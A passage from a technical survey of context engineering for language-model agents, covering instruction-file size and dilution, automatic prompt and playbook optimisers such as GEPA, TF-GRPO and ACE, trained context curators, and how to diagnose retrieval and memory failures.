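| 25 lines | 60.0% |
| 100 lines | 65.2% |
| 250 lines | 67.7% |
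| 500 lines | 64.0% |

The differences are not significant, and neither the instruction's position nor a contradictory instruction in another file had a detectable effect. Within sessions, each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 6% on average. Compliance also varied between tasks, from 45% to 84%. The experiment had only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of file size, so it cannot rule out a smaller one.

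In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code between 0 and 50 rules and measured how often it fixed software bugs. The success rate stayed between 59% and 67%. In a separate experiment, randomly chosen rules raised the rate as much as expert-written ones, from 50.0% to 63.8%. Much of this gain may be chance, because the agent with no rules scored 50.0% in this experiment and 60.3% in the first, on the same 58 tasks.

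Much of the difference between the results is probably because IFScale's keywords all apply to the same answer, while most lines in a real instruction file are irrelevant to any given task. Competition among instructions that apply at the same time may matter more than file length.

### The assortment model

Liu and colleagues treat the choice of instructions as an assortment problem, in which a shop decides which products to stock. A new instruction takes up tokens and may draw attention away from the others, just as a new product takes up shelf space and may reduce sales of the others.

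In their model, instruction $i$ is relevant in a share $p_i$ of sessions, and following it then brings a gain of $r_i$, which is negative if the instruction does harm. Its value if the agent always followed it is $w_i = p_i r_i$ per session. It has a length of $c_i$ tokens, and its compliance $q_i(S)$ depends on the whole file $S$. The value of the file is

$$R(S) = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, q_i(S) \;-\; \kappa \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

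where $\kappa$ is the token price, the cost of loading one token for one session.

On Fable 5.2, storing 1,000 tokens in the prompt cache and reading them in 49 later calls costs about 2 cents. Suppose a 40-token instruction gives the correct test command, is relevant in 20% of sessions, and saves 50 cents of wasted work when the agent follows it. Its value is 10 cents per session, as much as it costs to load 5,000 tokens, while its own tokens cost less than a tenth of a cent. Money alone is therefore rarely a reason to leave out a useful instruction. The stronger reason is dilution, which the model expresses as an assumption that adding instructions $T$ never raises the compliance of those already in the file:

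$$q_i(S \cup T) \le q_i(S)$$

### A limit on the size of the file

Liu and colleagues also assume that the agent has a limited capacity. If every instruction were relevant, it would follow at most $\bar{Q}$ of them per session on average, however many the file contained. Let $\bar{w}$ be the value of the best instruction. The gains from a file then cannot exceed $\bar{w}\bar{Q}$, so a file that is worth loading must satisfy

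$$\kappa \sum_{i \in S} c_i \;\le\; \bar{w}\,\bar{Q}$$

Suppose the benefit of following the best instruction equals the harm of loading 10,000 tokens, and the agent follows at most three instructions per session. Then any file longer than 30,000 tokens does more harm than good, however many candidate instructions past sessions have suggested.

The best file may be far smaller than this limit. The limit also gives little guidance when capacity is high. The best configuration on IFScale included about 344 of the 500 keywords, and a capacity of 344 would put the limit in the example at 3.4 million tokens, more than current context windows hold.

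### Why useful instructions can make a bad file

A natural way to build the file is to test each instruction alone and add every one that helps. Suppose each instruction is 50 tokens long and following it is worth 1,000 loaded tokens. An agent follows a single instruction 90% of the time, but follows at most 4.5 instructions per session on average. Each instruction has a net value of $0.9 \times 1{,}000 - 50 = 850$ tokens on its own, so all of them pass the test.

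| Instructions in the file | Average number followed | Value of the file, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 850 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4,250 |
| 100 | 4.5 | −500 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | −45,500 |

Each instruction after the fifth adds 50 tokens and no benefit. A file with 100 instructions is worse than no file, and the loss grows without limit as more candidates are added.

Without dilution, the agent would follow each instruction 90% of the time, whatever else the file contained. Each instruction would add 850, so loading all of them would be best as long as they fit in the token budget. The case against adding every useful instruction therefore depends on dilution.

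### What session transcripts reveal

Maintainers usually judge standing instructions from transcripts of past sessions. A transcript can show whether an instruction in the file was relevant, whether the agent followed it, and sometimes whether following it did harm. It does not show how much the instruction helped, because the maintainer has no version of the same session without it to compare. Transcripts reveal a missing instruction only when a reviewer notices a mistake that it would have prevented.

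How often the agent follows an instruction does not indicate how useful it is, so being ignored is not by itself a reason to delete an instruction. Liu and colleagues give an example with two instructions, each relevant in half of the sessions. Instruction A is very helpful, with a gain of 1, but the agent follows it only 10% of the time. Instruction B is slightly harmful, with a gain of −0.05, and the agent follows it 80% of the time.

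| File | Value per session |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.028 |
| A only | 0.249 |
| B only | −0.023 |
| Empty | 0 |

Deleting A, the ignored instruction, leaves only B, which is worse than an empty file. Deleting B instead raises compliance with A to 50% and makes the file about nine times as valuable. Choosing what to delete based on evidence of harm would have correctly removed B, provided that each instruction is either always helpful or always harmful.

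To decide whether a helpful instruction is worth its tokens, the maintainer has to measure the results of sessions with and without it, because transcripts can't show this either.

### When to add an instruction

A single mistake may be a fluke, but waiting for it to recur lets a real gap in the instructions do more damage. Liu and colleagues compare the expected harm from adding useless instructions with the harm from delay, for different values of $k$, the number of times a maintainer must see a mistake within a set window of sessions before adding an instruction. They prove that $k = 2$ is best when waiting for one more sighting does less harm than requiring a second sighting prevents, but more than requiring a third would prevent.

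Suppose there are 100 possible useless instructions. Each appears to be needed in 0.1% of sessions, and adding one costs \$10 in total. Reviewers notice a real gap in 10% of sessions, and each session without the right instruction costs \$5. Over 500 sessions, with a window of 50, the expected costs are:

- about \$444 if the maintainer adds an instruction after one sighting;
- at most \$124 after two sightings;
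- at least \$150 after three sightings.

If each session of delay cost \$50, seeing a mistake once would be enough reason to act, so a maintainer should respond immediately to one that deletes customer data. If each session of delay cost \$1, it would be better to wait until the mistake had been seen three times.

Review time also limits how fast the file can improve. If a person approves 10 edits a week, trying 200 candidates takes at least 20 weeks. Liu and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind makes some loss unavoidable, and that the loss grows in proportion to the number of candidates divided by the number of edits allowed.

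### Testing the model

To test whether more candidate instructions require a larger file, Liu and colleagues collected 3,200 instructions from real projects. They had a model rewrite 2,560 of them so that a program could check them, mostly as instructions to use a certain word in a certain type of text, such as an email. The other 640 were left unchanged, and following them added nothing to the score. Two models then wrote 60 texts with files of different sizes. The score was the number of relevant instructions followed, corrected for chance, minus 0.1 for every 39 tokens in the file.

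| Candidates | Best size, Haiku 4.5 | Best size, Sonnet 5.5 | Best size with free tokens, Haiku 4.5 | Best size with free tokens, Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 200 |
| 800 | 5 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| 3,200 | 10 | 40 | 200 | 200 |

The best size did not grow with the number of candidates, which fits the theory, but the small sizes depend heavily on the token price. At a price of 0.1, loading a 39-token instruction costs a tenth of the gain from following one. In the test command example, the cost was less than 1% of the gain, which favours the larger sizes in the last two columns.

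Loading every instruction was a mistake even when tokens were free. Sonnet 5.5 followed 23.8 relevant instructions when given a file of 200 of the 3,200 candidates, but only 4.0 when given all of them. It followed 91% of the relevant instructions in the 40-item file, but only 5% of those same instructions when it received all 3,200.

The experiment measured compliance with instructions about wording, not the quality of an agent's work. The instructions in each file were also chosen at random, so a maintainer who chose well might reach the best result with fewer.

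### Instructions that help one another

The assumption that an added instruction never helps the others is doubtful. For example, "Run the tests after every edit" is easier to follow if another line gives the test command.

Liu and colleagues give a counterexample that shows how much their results depend on this assumption. Instruction X has a negative net value on its own, so a maintainer who tested it alone would reject it. But including X raises compliance with instructions Y and Z from 10% to 90%. The best file contains all three and has a value of 15.1, while the best file without X has a value of 8.

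Their data also show signs of such help in small files. When the file grew from 20 to 40 instructions, with 3,200 candidates, Sonnet 5.5 followed 7.7 more relevant instructions, compared with the 5.0 predicted from its compliance with each instruction alone. The prediction used only six tasks per instruction, so the difference of 2.7 may be partly error.

The evidence for dilution is therefore strong for files with hundreds of instructions and weak for the median file, which has 39. A maintainer of a small file should worry more about wrong, outdated and redundant instructions than about the total number. Testing a new instruction together with the existing file is safer than testing it alone.

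### A procedure for maintainers

1. Include only what the agent needs and cannot find in the project's other files. Next to each instruction, record the mistake that prompted it, the date and the model, in a comment that the program removes before loading.
2. Replace an instruction with an automatic check wherever a program can do the checking. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's tests, an agent left outdated figures in the documentation in all three runs without a check, and in neither of the two runs that it completed with one. A written rule about estimating running times made no difference to an older model.
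3. Move instructions for one type of task into a file that the agent opens only for that task, and count those files when measuring growth.
4. Add an instruction after two sightings of the same gap, or after one if the mistake is expensive.
5. Set a token limit for the file. When the file reaches it, every addition requires a deletion.
6. Delete instructions that do harm or have gone out of date. A language model can help to find the outdated ones, but it should run more than once. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's test, one run of Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of 47 known outdated statements, and three runs together found 64%.
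7. Before deleting an instruction that the agent ignores, reword it or remove a competing one, and see whether compliance improves.
8. After a change of model, repeat the task that prompted each instruction, with and without it. Delete the instruction if the mistake no longer happens.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tried the last step on five past failures. The agent completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure did not recur even without the fix. The 30 runs took 10 minutes and cost about \$3.55. Three runs per version are too few to justify a deletion, because a mistake that happens 30% of the time has a 34% chance of not appearing in three runs. Ten runs would reduce that chance to 3% and cost about \$1.20 at the same rate.

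## Letting a language model write and revise the context

The procedure above relies on a person to read transcripts, notice repeated mistakes and edit the file. A language model can do much of this work. Given records of past attempts, it can diagnose what went wrong and write instructions for the next attempt. Researchers have also trained small models to edit an agent's context while the agent works.

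### The shared loop

Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who compared several automatic methods in November 2026, describe them all with one formula. The aim is a context $\pi$ that performs as well as possible on a dataset $D$ of questions $x$ and correct responses $y$. Each new context comes from

$$\pi = \phi_V\Big(\big\{E(x,t,y) \;\big|\; t \sim \text{LLM}(x,\pi^-),\; (x,y)\sim D\big\} \;\Big|\; \pi^- \sim \Pi\Big)$$

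The formula has three steps:

1. Rollout: the program takes an earlier draft $\pi^-$ from a collection $\Pi$, and the model attempts the questions with it. Each attempt leaves a record $t$.
2. Extraction: a model reads the question, the record and the correct response, and writes a lesson, $E(x,t,y)$.
3. Consolidation: the function $\phi_V$ combines the lessons into a new context, guided by the measured performance $V$.

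The program then repeats the loop. Suppose the router company's assistant attempts 100 past questions and often gives R300 owners instructions for the R200. Extraction might produce the lesson "check the model number before describing a reset". Consolidation adds it to the assistant's instructions, and the next round shows whether the mistake has stopped.

The loop leaves the model's weights alone, so it works with models that developers can only rent.

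### Rewriting a prompt

*TextGrad* (2024) is modelled on backpropagation, the calculation in neural-network training that finds how much each weight contributed to an error, but it passes back written criticism instead of numbers. The developer lays out the system as a graph, such as one where a prompt leads to an answer and the answer leads to a score. A language model first comments on the answer, then uses that comment to write feedback on the prompt. A further call rewrites the prompt to follow the feedback, with each round revising a single draft.

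Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, keep a pool of drafts instead. Each round of their method works as follows:

1. GEPA picks a draft from the pool and runs it on a few training tasks.
2. A model reads the draft, the records of the attempts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. It then proposes new instructions.
3. GEPA runs the new draft on the same tasks. If the score improves, the draft joins the pool, and GEPA also scores it on a separate validation set.

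When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the draft with the best average on the validation set.

A search that always revises the best draft tends to get stuck, because it develops one good idea and neglects the others. GEPA instead considers every draft that has the top score on at least one validation task, unless another draft does at least as well on every task and better on some. It chooses among these drafts at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks each one leads. Suppose draft A succeeds on tasks 1 and 2, and draft B succeeds only on task 3. GEPA revises A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, so whatever B got right on task 3 can survive. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best draft.

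### Keeping a list of lessons

The next method adapts GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a way of training a model's weights. The model attempts the same task several times, and attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (TF-GRPO, 2025), from a team at Tencent, keeps GRPO's comparison within a group but expresses the result as text instead of a number. The method makes five attempts at each task and has a model summarise each attempt. If some attempts succeeded and others failed, the model compares them and writes down what made the difference. It then adds, changes or deletes entries in a library of such lessons, or leaves the library as it is. The library starts empty and goes into the context of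 every later task.

On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, TF-GRPO raised accuracy by 5.4 points when the model compared five attempts per task, and by 1.4 points when it made only one. Lessons that the model wrote without attempting any tasks lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the damage that a full rewrite can do. An earlier method had the model rewrite its entire store of lessons at every step. At step 60 the store had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the store to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent reached with no lessons.

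Their method, ACE, stores lessons as short separate entries in a playbook. Each entry has an identifier, a strategy or common mistake, and counters for how often it helped or harmed. Language models play three roles. The generator attempts tasks and marks which entries were useful or misleading, the reflector draws lessons from the attempts, and the curator turns the lessons into new entries. Ordinary code merges the new entries into the playbook and removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, so no model rewrites the whole text.

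The playbook tends to grow, so the file size limits from the previous section apply here too. Agrawal and colleagues found that, on average, the optimisers with the best scores produced shorter prompts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that short prompts lose details that agents need, though they accept that some tasks, such as HotpotQA, do better with brief instructions. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) does not fix the length in advance, and has a model revise both the contexts and the procedure for writing them. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. The method reached higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks with 4.8 times fewer attempts.

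### Results in the original papers

The TextGrad row comes from Agrawal and colleagues' tests, and each of the other rows comes from the method's own paper. AppWorld is the set of simulated apps described earlier, and WebWalkerQA is a set of questions that require browsing websites to answer.

| Method | Answering model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | GPT-4.1 Mini | Average of six tasks | 53.0 | 59.1 |
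| GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | The same six tasks | 53.0 | 65.2 |
| GEPA | Qwen3 8B | The same six tasks | 45.2 | 54.9 |
| TF-GRPO | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| TF-GRPO | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 73.3 |
| TF-GRPO | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | WebWalkerQA | 63.2 | 67.8 |
| ACE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld | 42.4 | 59.4 |
| ACE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Two financial tests | 69.1 | 81.9 |

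GEPA also improved Qwen3 8B more on average than training the model's weights with GRPO. GEPA raised its average by 9.6 points using between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task, while GRPO raised it by 3.7 points using 24,000. GRPO did better only on AIME 2025. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also added 9.0 points on GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for that model.

The TF-GRPO paper makes a similar but less convincing comparison. It contrasts a learning cost of about \$18 with the \$10,000 or more that other teams spent training 32-billion-parameter models that scored lower on AIME. But the much larger DeepSeek model already scored 80.0% on AIME 2024 without TF-GRPO, while the best of the trained models scored 67.0%. The gains are also small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 5.4 points is between one and two problems, although the scores are averaged over 32 runs.

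ACE depends on reliable feedback. On AppWorld it scored 57.2 without access to correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code had run. FiNER, which tests labelling terms in financial reports, provides no such feedback. Without correct answers, ACE scored 71.1% there, against 70.7% for the unassisted model, and a version that kept learning during the test scored 67.3%.

A long playbook also costs more to use. On AppWorld, an agent used 366,000 input tokens per task with ACE's contexts and 169,000 with GEPA's. A prompt cache supplied 91.8% of ACE's input, which cut its input bill by 82.6%, but caching would also cut the bill for GEPA's shorter prompt.

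### A comparison on equal terms

These papers hardly share a benchmark, so their results do not show which method is best. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran the methods under the same conditions on five datasets:

- MATH500, competition mathematics;
- HotpotQA, with the documents supplied;
- IFBench, requests with detailed constraints on the answer;
- MiddleMatch, which gives a list of names and asks which one stands between two others;
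- AppWorld.

The experiments used three small models, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 8B, and each was repeated with five random seeds. Two baselines needed no optimisation. One was a prompt to solve the problem step by step, and the other added three of the model's own successful answers to the context as examples.

GEPA, TF-GRPO and ACE all improved Qwen3 8B's validation scores on the four datasets checked. TextGrad lost more than 15 points on HotpotQA, so the researchers left it out of the later tests. The methods used the validation data to choose their final contexts, and most of the gains did not carry over to held-out questions. ACE, for example, gained more than 20 points on IFBench's validation set but 0.6 points on its test set.

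The next table subtracts the better baseline's test score from the score of the best automatic method. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Dataset | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiddleMatch | −3.7 | +12.9* | +9.4* |
| IFBench | +1.0 | +6.9* | +8.2* |
| MATH500 | −1.1 | −4.1 | +0.8 |
| HotpotQA | 0.0 | −0.1 | +4.2* |
| AppWorld | +0.6 | +2.4 | +2.2 |

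Only 5 of the 15 settings show a significant improvement, and the comparison favours the automatic methods, because it uses whichever of the three had the best test score. A developer would have to pick one in advance, and no method won consistently. On AppWorld, for example, TF-GRPO did best with Qwen3 8B and ACE with Ministral.

Two of the five gains also have little to do with revision. Both significant results on IFBench came from GEPA, which starts from a different prompt template than the baselines. That template accounts for nearly all of the lead, because GEPA's final prompt scored 1.2 points lower than its starting prompt with Gemma 4 and only 0.8 points higher with Ministral. In the other three significant settings, revision added between 3.1 and 9.4 points.

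On Qwen3 8B, the gain also did not correlate significantly with the number of model calls or tokens used in optimisation. This test covers one model and four datasets, so it could miss a modest effect. The researchers suggest that the extra calls may go to testing poor drafts or rewording similar instructions.

### Varied failures and answer formats

Zhang, Xu and colleagues suspected that the methods work when a model keeps failing in the same way. To test this, they had a language model write a one-sentence diagnosis of each failed attempt, converted the diagnoses into embeddings and calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of failure a sample contains. For 100 diagnoses, the score would range from 1 if they were all identical to 100 if they had nothing in common.

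Gains were smaller where failures were more varied, with a correlation of −0.5, so variety of failure accounts for about a quarter of the variation in gains. The correlation remained significant with controls for the dataset and the starting score. MiddleMatch, where every question has the same form, had the least varied failures and some of the largest gains. The correlation was significant for the GEPA and TF-GRPO methods but not for ACE, perhaps because ACE adds entries without rewriting old ones.

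The lessons stayed about equally varied from round to round. If the methods were finding general principles behind many separate mistakes, the variety should have fallen.

Many of the successful lessons concerned the form of the answer. Ministral often gave the right answer to a HotpotQA question inside a long sentence, which the exact-match score counted as wrong, and the automatic methods taught it to be brief. On MATH500, Gemma 4 often failed to put its final answer in the required box. TF-GRPO raised its score from 67.7% to 73.8%, but when the researchers had another model extract the final answers from the responses marked wrong, the score before optimisation was 91.1% and the gain shrank to 1.5 points.

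Better formatting helps a developer whose program has to read the answer, but it is not better reasoning, and a stricter output format may achieve it more easily. Formatting errors can also sharply lower a score. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's reward so that it searched for harmful prompts, GEPA added trivia about honey and dolphins to the instructions. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the format rule instead of an answer.

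Turning attempts into lessons can lose information too. On MiddleMatch, Qwen3 8B scored 46.1% with three complete examples in its context and 37.7% with TF-GRPO's lessons. But examples can also reduce accuracy. On MATH500, Ministral scored 26.5% with three long examples of hard problems and 88.3% with the lessons. With the examples, 64.3% of its responses gave the answer to one of the examples instead of the question.

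### Larger and newer models

Small models are a demanding test for these methods, because the same model has to solve the tasks and diagnose its own mistakes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the GEPA and TF-GRPO tests on Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. On MiddleMatch, both methods beat the step-by-step baseline at every size, with especially large gains at 235 billion. At that size on IFBench, they only matched the baseline. Neither method gave reliable gains on MATH500 or HotpotQA, and some improvements at small sizes disappeared or reversed as the model grew. Results showed no trend across five generations of similarly sized Qwen models, from Qwen1.5 to Qwen3.5.

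Using a larger model only to write the lessons had mixed effects. With a 32-billion-parameter model as the writer, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's score on MiddleMatch to 60.4%, about the same as the larger model's own score of 60.7%. On MATH500 and HotpotQA, the larger writer sometimes produced worse contexts than the small one.

ACE's results look better on larger models. The next table shows the change in the agent's completion rate on AppWorld's 168 standard test tasks after ACE had built its playbook. The first three rows are from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, and the last three are from the ACE paper.

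| Answering model | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | −0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | +4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +6.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +12.5 |

All three large models improved, but only one of the three small ones did. Differences in set-up may explain part of this, and GPT-5.1 gained only eight tasks. Still, knowing how particular apps behave helps on AppWorld, and a capable model can work this out from its own failures and write it down.

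Independent evidence on TF-GRPO is less favourable. *Escaping the Context Bottleneck*, which proposes a rival method, tested it with four commercial models on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. TF-GRPO raised the success rate of the weakest agent, GPT-4o mini, from 12.7% to 20.0%. The other three did worse with it than with their ordinary history; Gemini 3.0 Flash, for example, fell from 36.4% to 32.7%.

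The small-model results therefore do not rule out gains on large models, but the gains depend heavily on the task. None of these tests includes a leading model from late 2026. Newer models make fewer of the formatting mistakes that these methods often corrected, so they probably have less to gain on simple tasks.

### Optimising under several limits

Most of these methods maximise one score, but a company may also want the assistant to stay below a certain number of tool calls or to refer only a few customers to a person. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, write each requirement as a separate limit:

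$$\max_p \; R(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(p) \le \tau_i \quad \text{for every requirement } i$$

Here $R(p)$ is the task score with prompt $p$, $C_i(p)$ is the cost on requirement $i$, and $\tau_i$ is its limit. CAPO ranks prompts by

$$J(p) = R(p) - \sum_i \lambda_i \big(C_i(p) - \tau_i\big)$$

and adjusts the weights $\lambda_i$ after every round. A weight rises while the best prompts break its limit and falls when they are within it.

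Suppose the router company wants the assistant to pass at most 20% of customers to staff, and $\lambda$ is 1. Prompt A solves 80% of cases and passes on 30% of customers, so it scores $0.80 - 0.10 = 0.70$. Prompt B solves 74% and passes on 18%, so it scores $0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76$, and CAPO ranks it higher. If the best prompts kept passing on too many customers, $\lambda$ would grow until prompts like A dropped out of the pool.

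Dong and colleagues tested customer-service agents in three fields with two models. In all six combinations, CAPO or its trained version, DCAPO, met every limit, while each rival optimiser did so in at most one. DCAPO uses GRPO to train the model that rewrites the prompts, but not the agent. The rewriting model learns first from CAPO's successful edits, then from how the agent behaves with the model's own edits.

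### Training a separate curator

The optimisers above write one text and reuse it for every task. *Escaping the Context Bottleneck* instead trains a small model, ContextCurator, to rewrite the agent's working memory at every step. The curator is a version of Qwen2.5-7B, and the agent is a larger commercial model that the researchers cannot retrain. At step $t$,

$$m_t = \text{Curator}(m_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = \text{Agent}(m_t, o_t)$$

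where $m_t$ is the memory, $o_t$ is the latest web page or search result, and $a_t$ is the agent's action. On a shopping site, the curator should drop advertisements and menus but keep a price that the agent will need ten steps later.

The reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it does not. GRPO trains the curator on four attempts at each web task and eight at each search question. If one of four attempts succeeds, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, the advantages are zero and the curator learns nothing from that task.

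Every memory in an attempt receives the same advantage, so the credit assignment problem described earlier remains. The paper attributes all differences in reward to the curator because the agent's weights do not change. But an unchanged agent can act differently on identical input, as the repeated runs of coding agents showed, so some of the differences in reward are random.

The comparison on WebArena used the agent's full history, with old web pages replaced by placeholders. Tokens are the total over a task.

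| Agent | Success, full history | Success, with curator | Tokens, full history | Tokens, with curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 36.4% | 41.2% | 47,400 | 43,300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.3% | 32.1% | 42,600 | 38,600 |
| GPT-4o | 27.3% | 30.3% | 41,500 | 40,800 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.7% | 21.8% | 49,100 | 32,500 |

These percentages fit a test of 165 tasks, so Gemini 3.0 Flash completed 68 tasks instead of 60. Seven of the eight extra tasks involved maps, where the agent has to remember locations. If the two versions gave different results on 20% of tasks, this gain could be due to chance, while GPT-4o mini's gain of 15 tasks would be statistically significant.

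Training improved the curator. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the success rate was 13.9% with the 7-billion-parameter curator before training and 21.8% after it. With an untrained GPT-4o as curator, the rate was 21.2%, and with an untrained Gemini 3.0 Flash it was 23.6%.

The pattern was similar on DeepSearch, a set of questions that require repeated searches. The curator raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's success rate from 53.9% to 57.1% and cut its token use from 46,700 to 6,600. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the success rate was 34.9% with the trained curator, 35.0% with GPT-4o as curator and 42.1% with Gemini 3.0 Flash as curator. Asking a stronger model to curate can thus work better than training a small one, but the small model is cheaper, which matters because the curator adds a model call to every step.

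Another option is to train the agent to manage its own context, as *EvoDS* (Yang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) does for data analysis. A manager agent gives subtasks to specialists, which condense their results before returning them. Reinforcement learning trains the analysis, the creation of new tools and the condensing together. The system scored 28.9% higher on average than other open-source data-science agents on four benchmarks and never ran out of tokens. These results reflect all three parts of the training, so they don't isolate the effect of condensing. The approach requires access to the agent's weights.

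## Keeping an assembled context reliable in use

A context that scores well in tests can still go wrong in use, as the history grows and errors, old facts and outside text get into it. Breunig (2025), in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, described four types of failure:

- **Poisoning:** an error gets into the context and the model keeps referring to it.
- **Distraction:** the context grows so long that the model leans on it too heavily and neglects its training.
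- **Confusion:** irrelevant material in the context lowers the quality of the answer.
- **Clash:** parts of the context contradict one another.

The examples of poisoning and distraction come from tests in which Google's Gemini 2.5 played Pokémon games. When a mistaken goal got into the agent's context, the agent could pursue it for a long time. Once the history grew well past 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. For confusion, Breunig cites a small Llama model that failed a task with 46 tools described in its context but succeeded with 19. The example of clash is an experiment that split complete requests into several messages. Scores fell by 39% on average because models answered too early and then relied on their own wrong attempts.

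In an October talk, *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) keeps the same four types and gives a clearer case of poisoning. In the 1996 game Pokémon Red, the player has to bring a thirsty guard lemonade, but in the 2004 remake the drink is tea. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing the original, concluded several times that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. Breunig also turns off the memory feature in ChatGPT and Claude because the models mix up notes about work with notes about a family project.

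The types overlap. Breunig lists the split requests under clash but explains the result as confusion. The types are useful for describing a failure, but to repair one, a developer has to find where it began.

### Tracing a failed run

Suppose the router company's assistant gives a wrong answer, and a developer knows which fact it needed. Four checks, in this order, locate the failure:

1. Did the store contain the fact? The developer searches the manuals and memory entries, including older versions of each entry.
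2. Did the retriever return it? The answer is in the list of retrieved items.
3. Did it survive packing? The developer searches the exact text that the program sent to the model.
4. Did the model use it? If the text contained the fact and the answer was still wrong, the failure is here.

The developer repairs the step where a check first gets the answer "no". If the question needed several facts, the developer checks each one and repairs the earliest failure. *MemFail* (2026) includes an example that fails the second check. A user had said that Amara writes postcards to her old teacher only when she is in her hometown. The retriever returned an entry about "certain visits to places", without the hometown condition, and the model answered "maybe" when the correct answer was no.

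Suppose the assistant answers 400 questions, gets 100 wrong, and the developer traces all 100. The last column estimates how many of these failures a perfect repair at each point would fix, assuming the repaired questions then succeed at later points as often as the other questions do.

| Where the fact was lost | Failures | Expected repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the store | 20 | 16 |
| In the store, not retrieved | 30 | 26 |
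| Retrieved, dropped in packing | 25 | 23 |
| In the context, not used | 25 | 25 |

A packer that never dropped a needed fact could repair at most 25 of the 100 failures, because in 50 the fact never reached the packer and in another 25 it was already in the context. The expected number of repairs is about 23, since the model answered correctly in only 300 of the 325 cases where it had the fact. Even 23 is probably too high, because questions that fail are often harder than average. A packer that also removed distracting text might repair some of the 25 failures where the fact was already in the context.

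Reading the records can mislead, so a diagnosis is worth confirming by substitution. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, run the same questions three ways: normally, with perfect retrieval from the agent's own store, and with the original evidence placed directly in the context. If accuracy is 70%, 82% and 94%, retrieval accounts for 12 points of the lost accuracy, writing to the store for 12, and the model's use of the evidence for the remaining 6. The method doesn't test packing separately, but a developer can add a run that forces the needed item past the packer.

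In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied failures in an assistant that remembers text and images. They replaced each stage's output with a correct one and checked whether the answer recovered. This traced 394 of 467 failures to a stage, with 38% beginning in answering, 34% in retrieval, 18% in writing entries and 10% in updating them. They also planted errors in the memory and reran the conversations. Of the 267 answers that became wrong, 209 recovered when they restored the original fact, but 55 were chance changes or also occurred after a harmless edit. Without a control run, they would have attributed those 55 to the planted errors too.

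*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tested nine set-ups on the LoCoMo benchmark. Depending on the set-up, the model lacked the information it needed on 11% to 46% of questions, and had relevant information but answered wrongly on only 4% to 8%. The first group includes both questions whose facts were never stored and questions whose facts the retriever missed, and these two problems need different fixes.

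Many failures go unnoticed, so developers cannot trace them. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, as similar entries accumulated, an agent searching its raw history rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value belonging to someone else. The prompt discouraged declining, which may exaggerate the effect. Accuracy also fell when a request depended on a memory without naming it, such as drafting an email to "my gym". Most of the failed replies looked complete, and the agent asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of them. Regularly asking the agent questions with known answers finds such failures sooner than waiting for complaints.

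### Changing the answering model

Developers often patch a prompt with one-line fixes until it suits the behaviour of a single, ageing model. *Avoiding Prompt Debt & Other Context Failures* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), the abstract of another talk by Breunig, calls this accumulation of fixes prompt debt. The debt becomes a problem when the developer changes models.

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tuned prompts for solving chess puzzles and ran them unchanged on other models. Across 49 pairs of models, the average score rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. Many of the changes were small. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, raised the scores of all seven others by 0.2 to 3.1 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had gained the most from its own prompt, but that prompt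 lowered the scores of five of the seven others.

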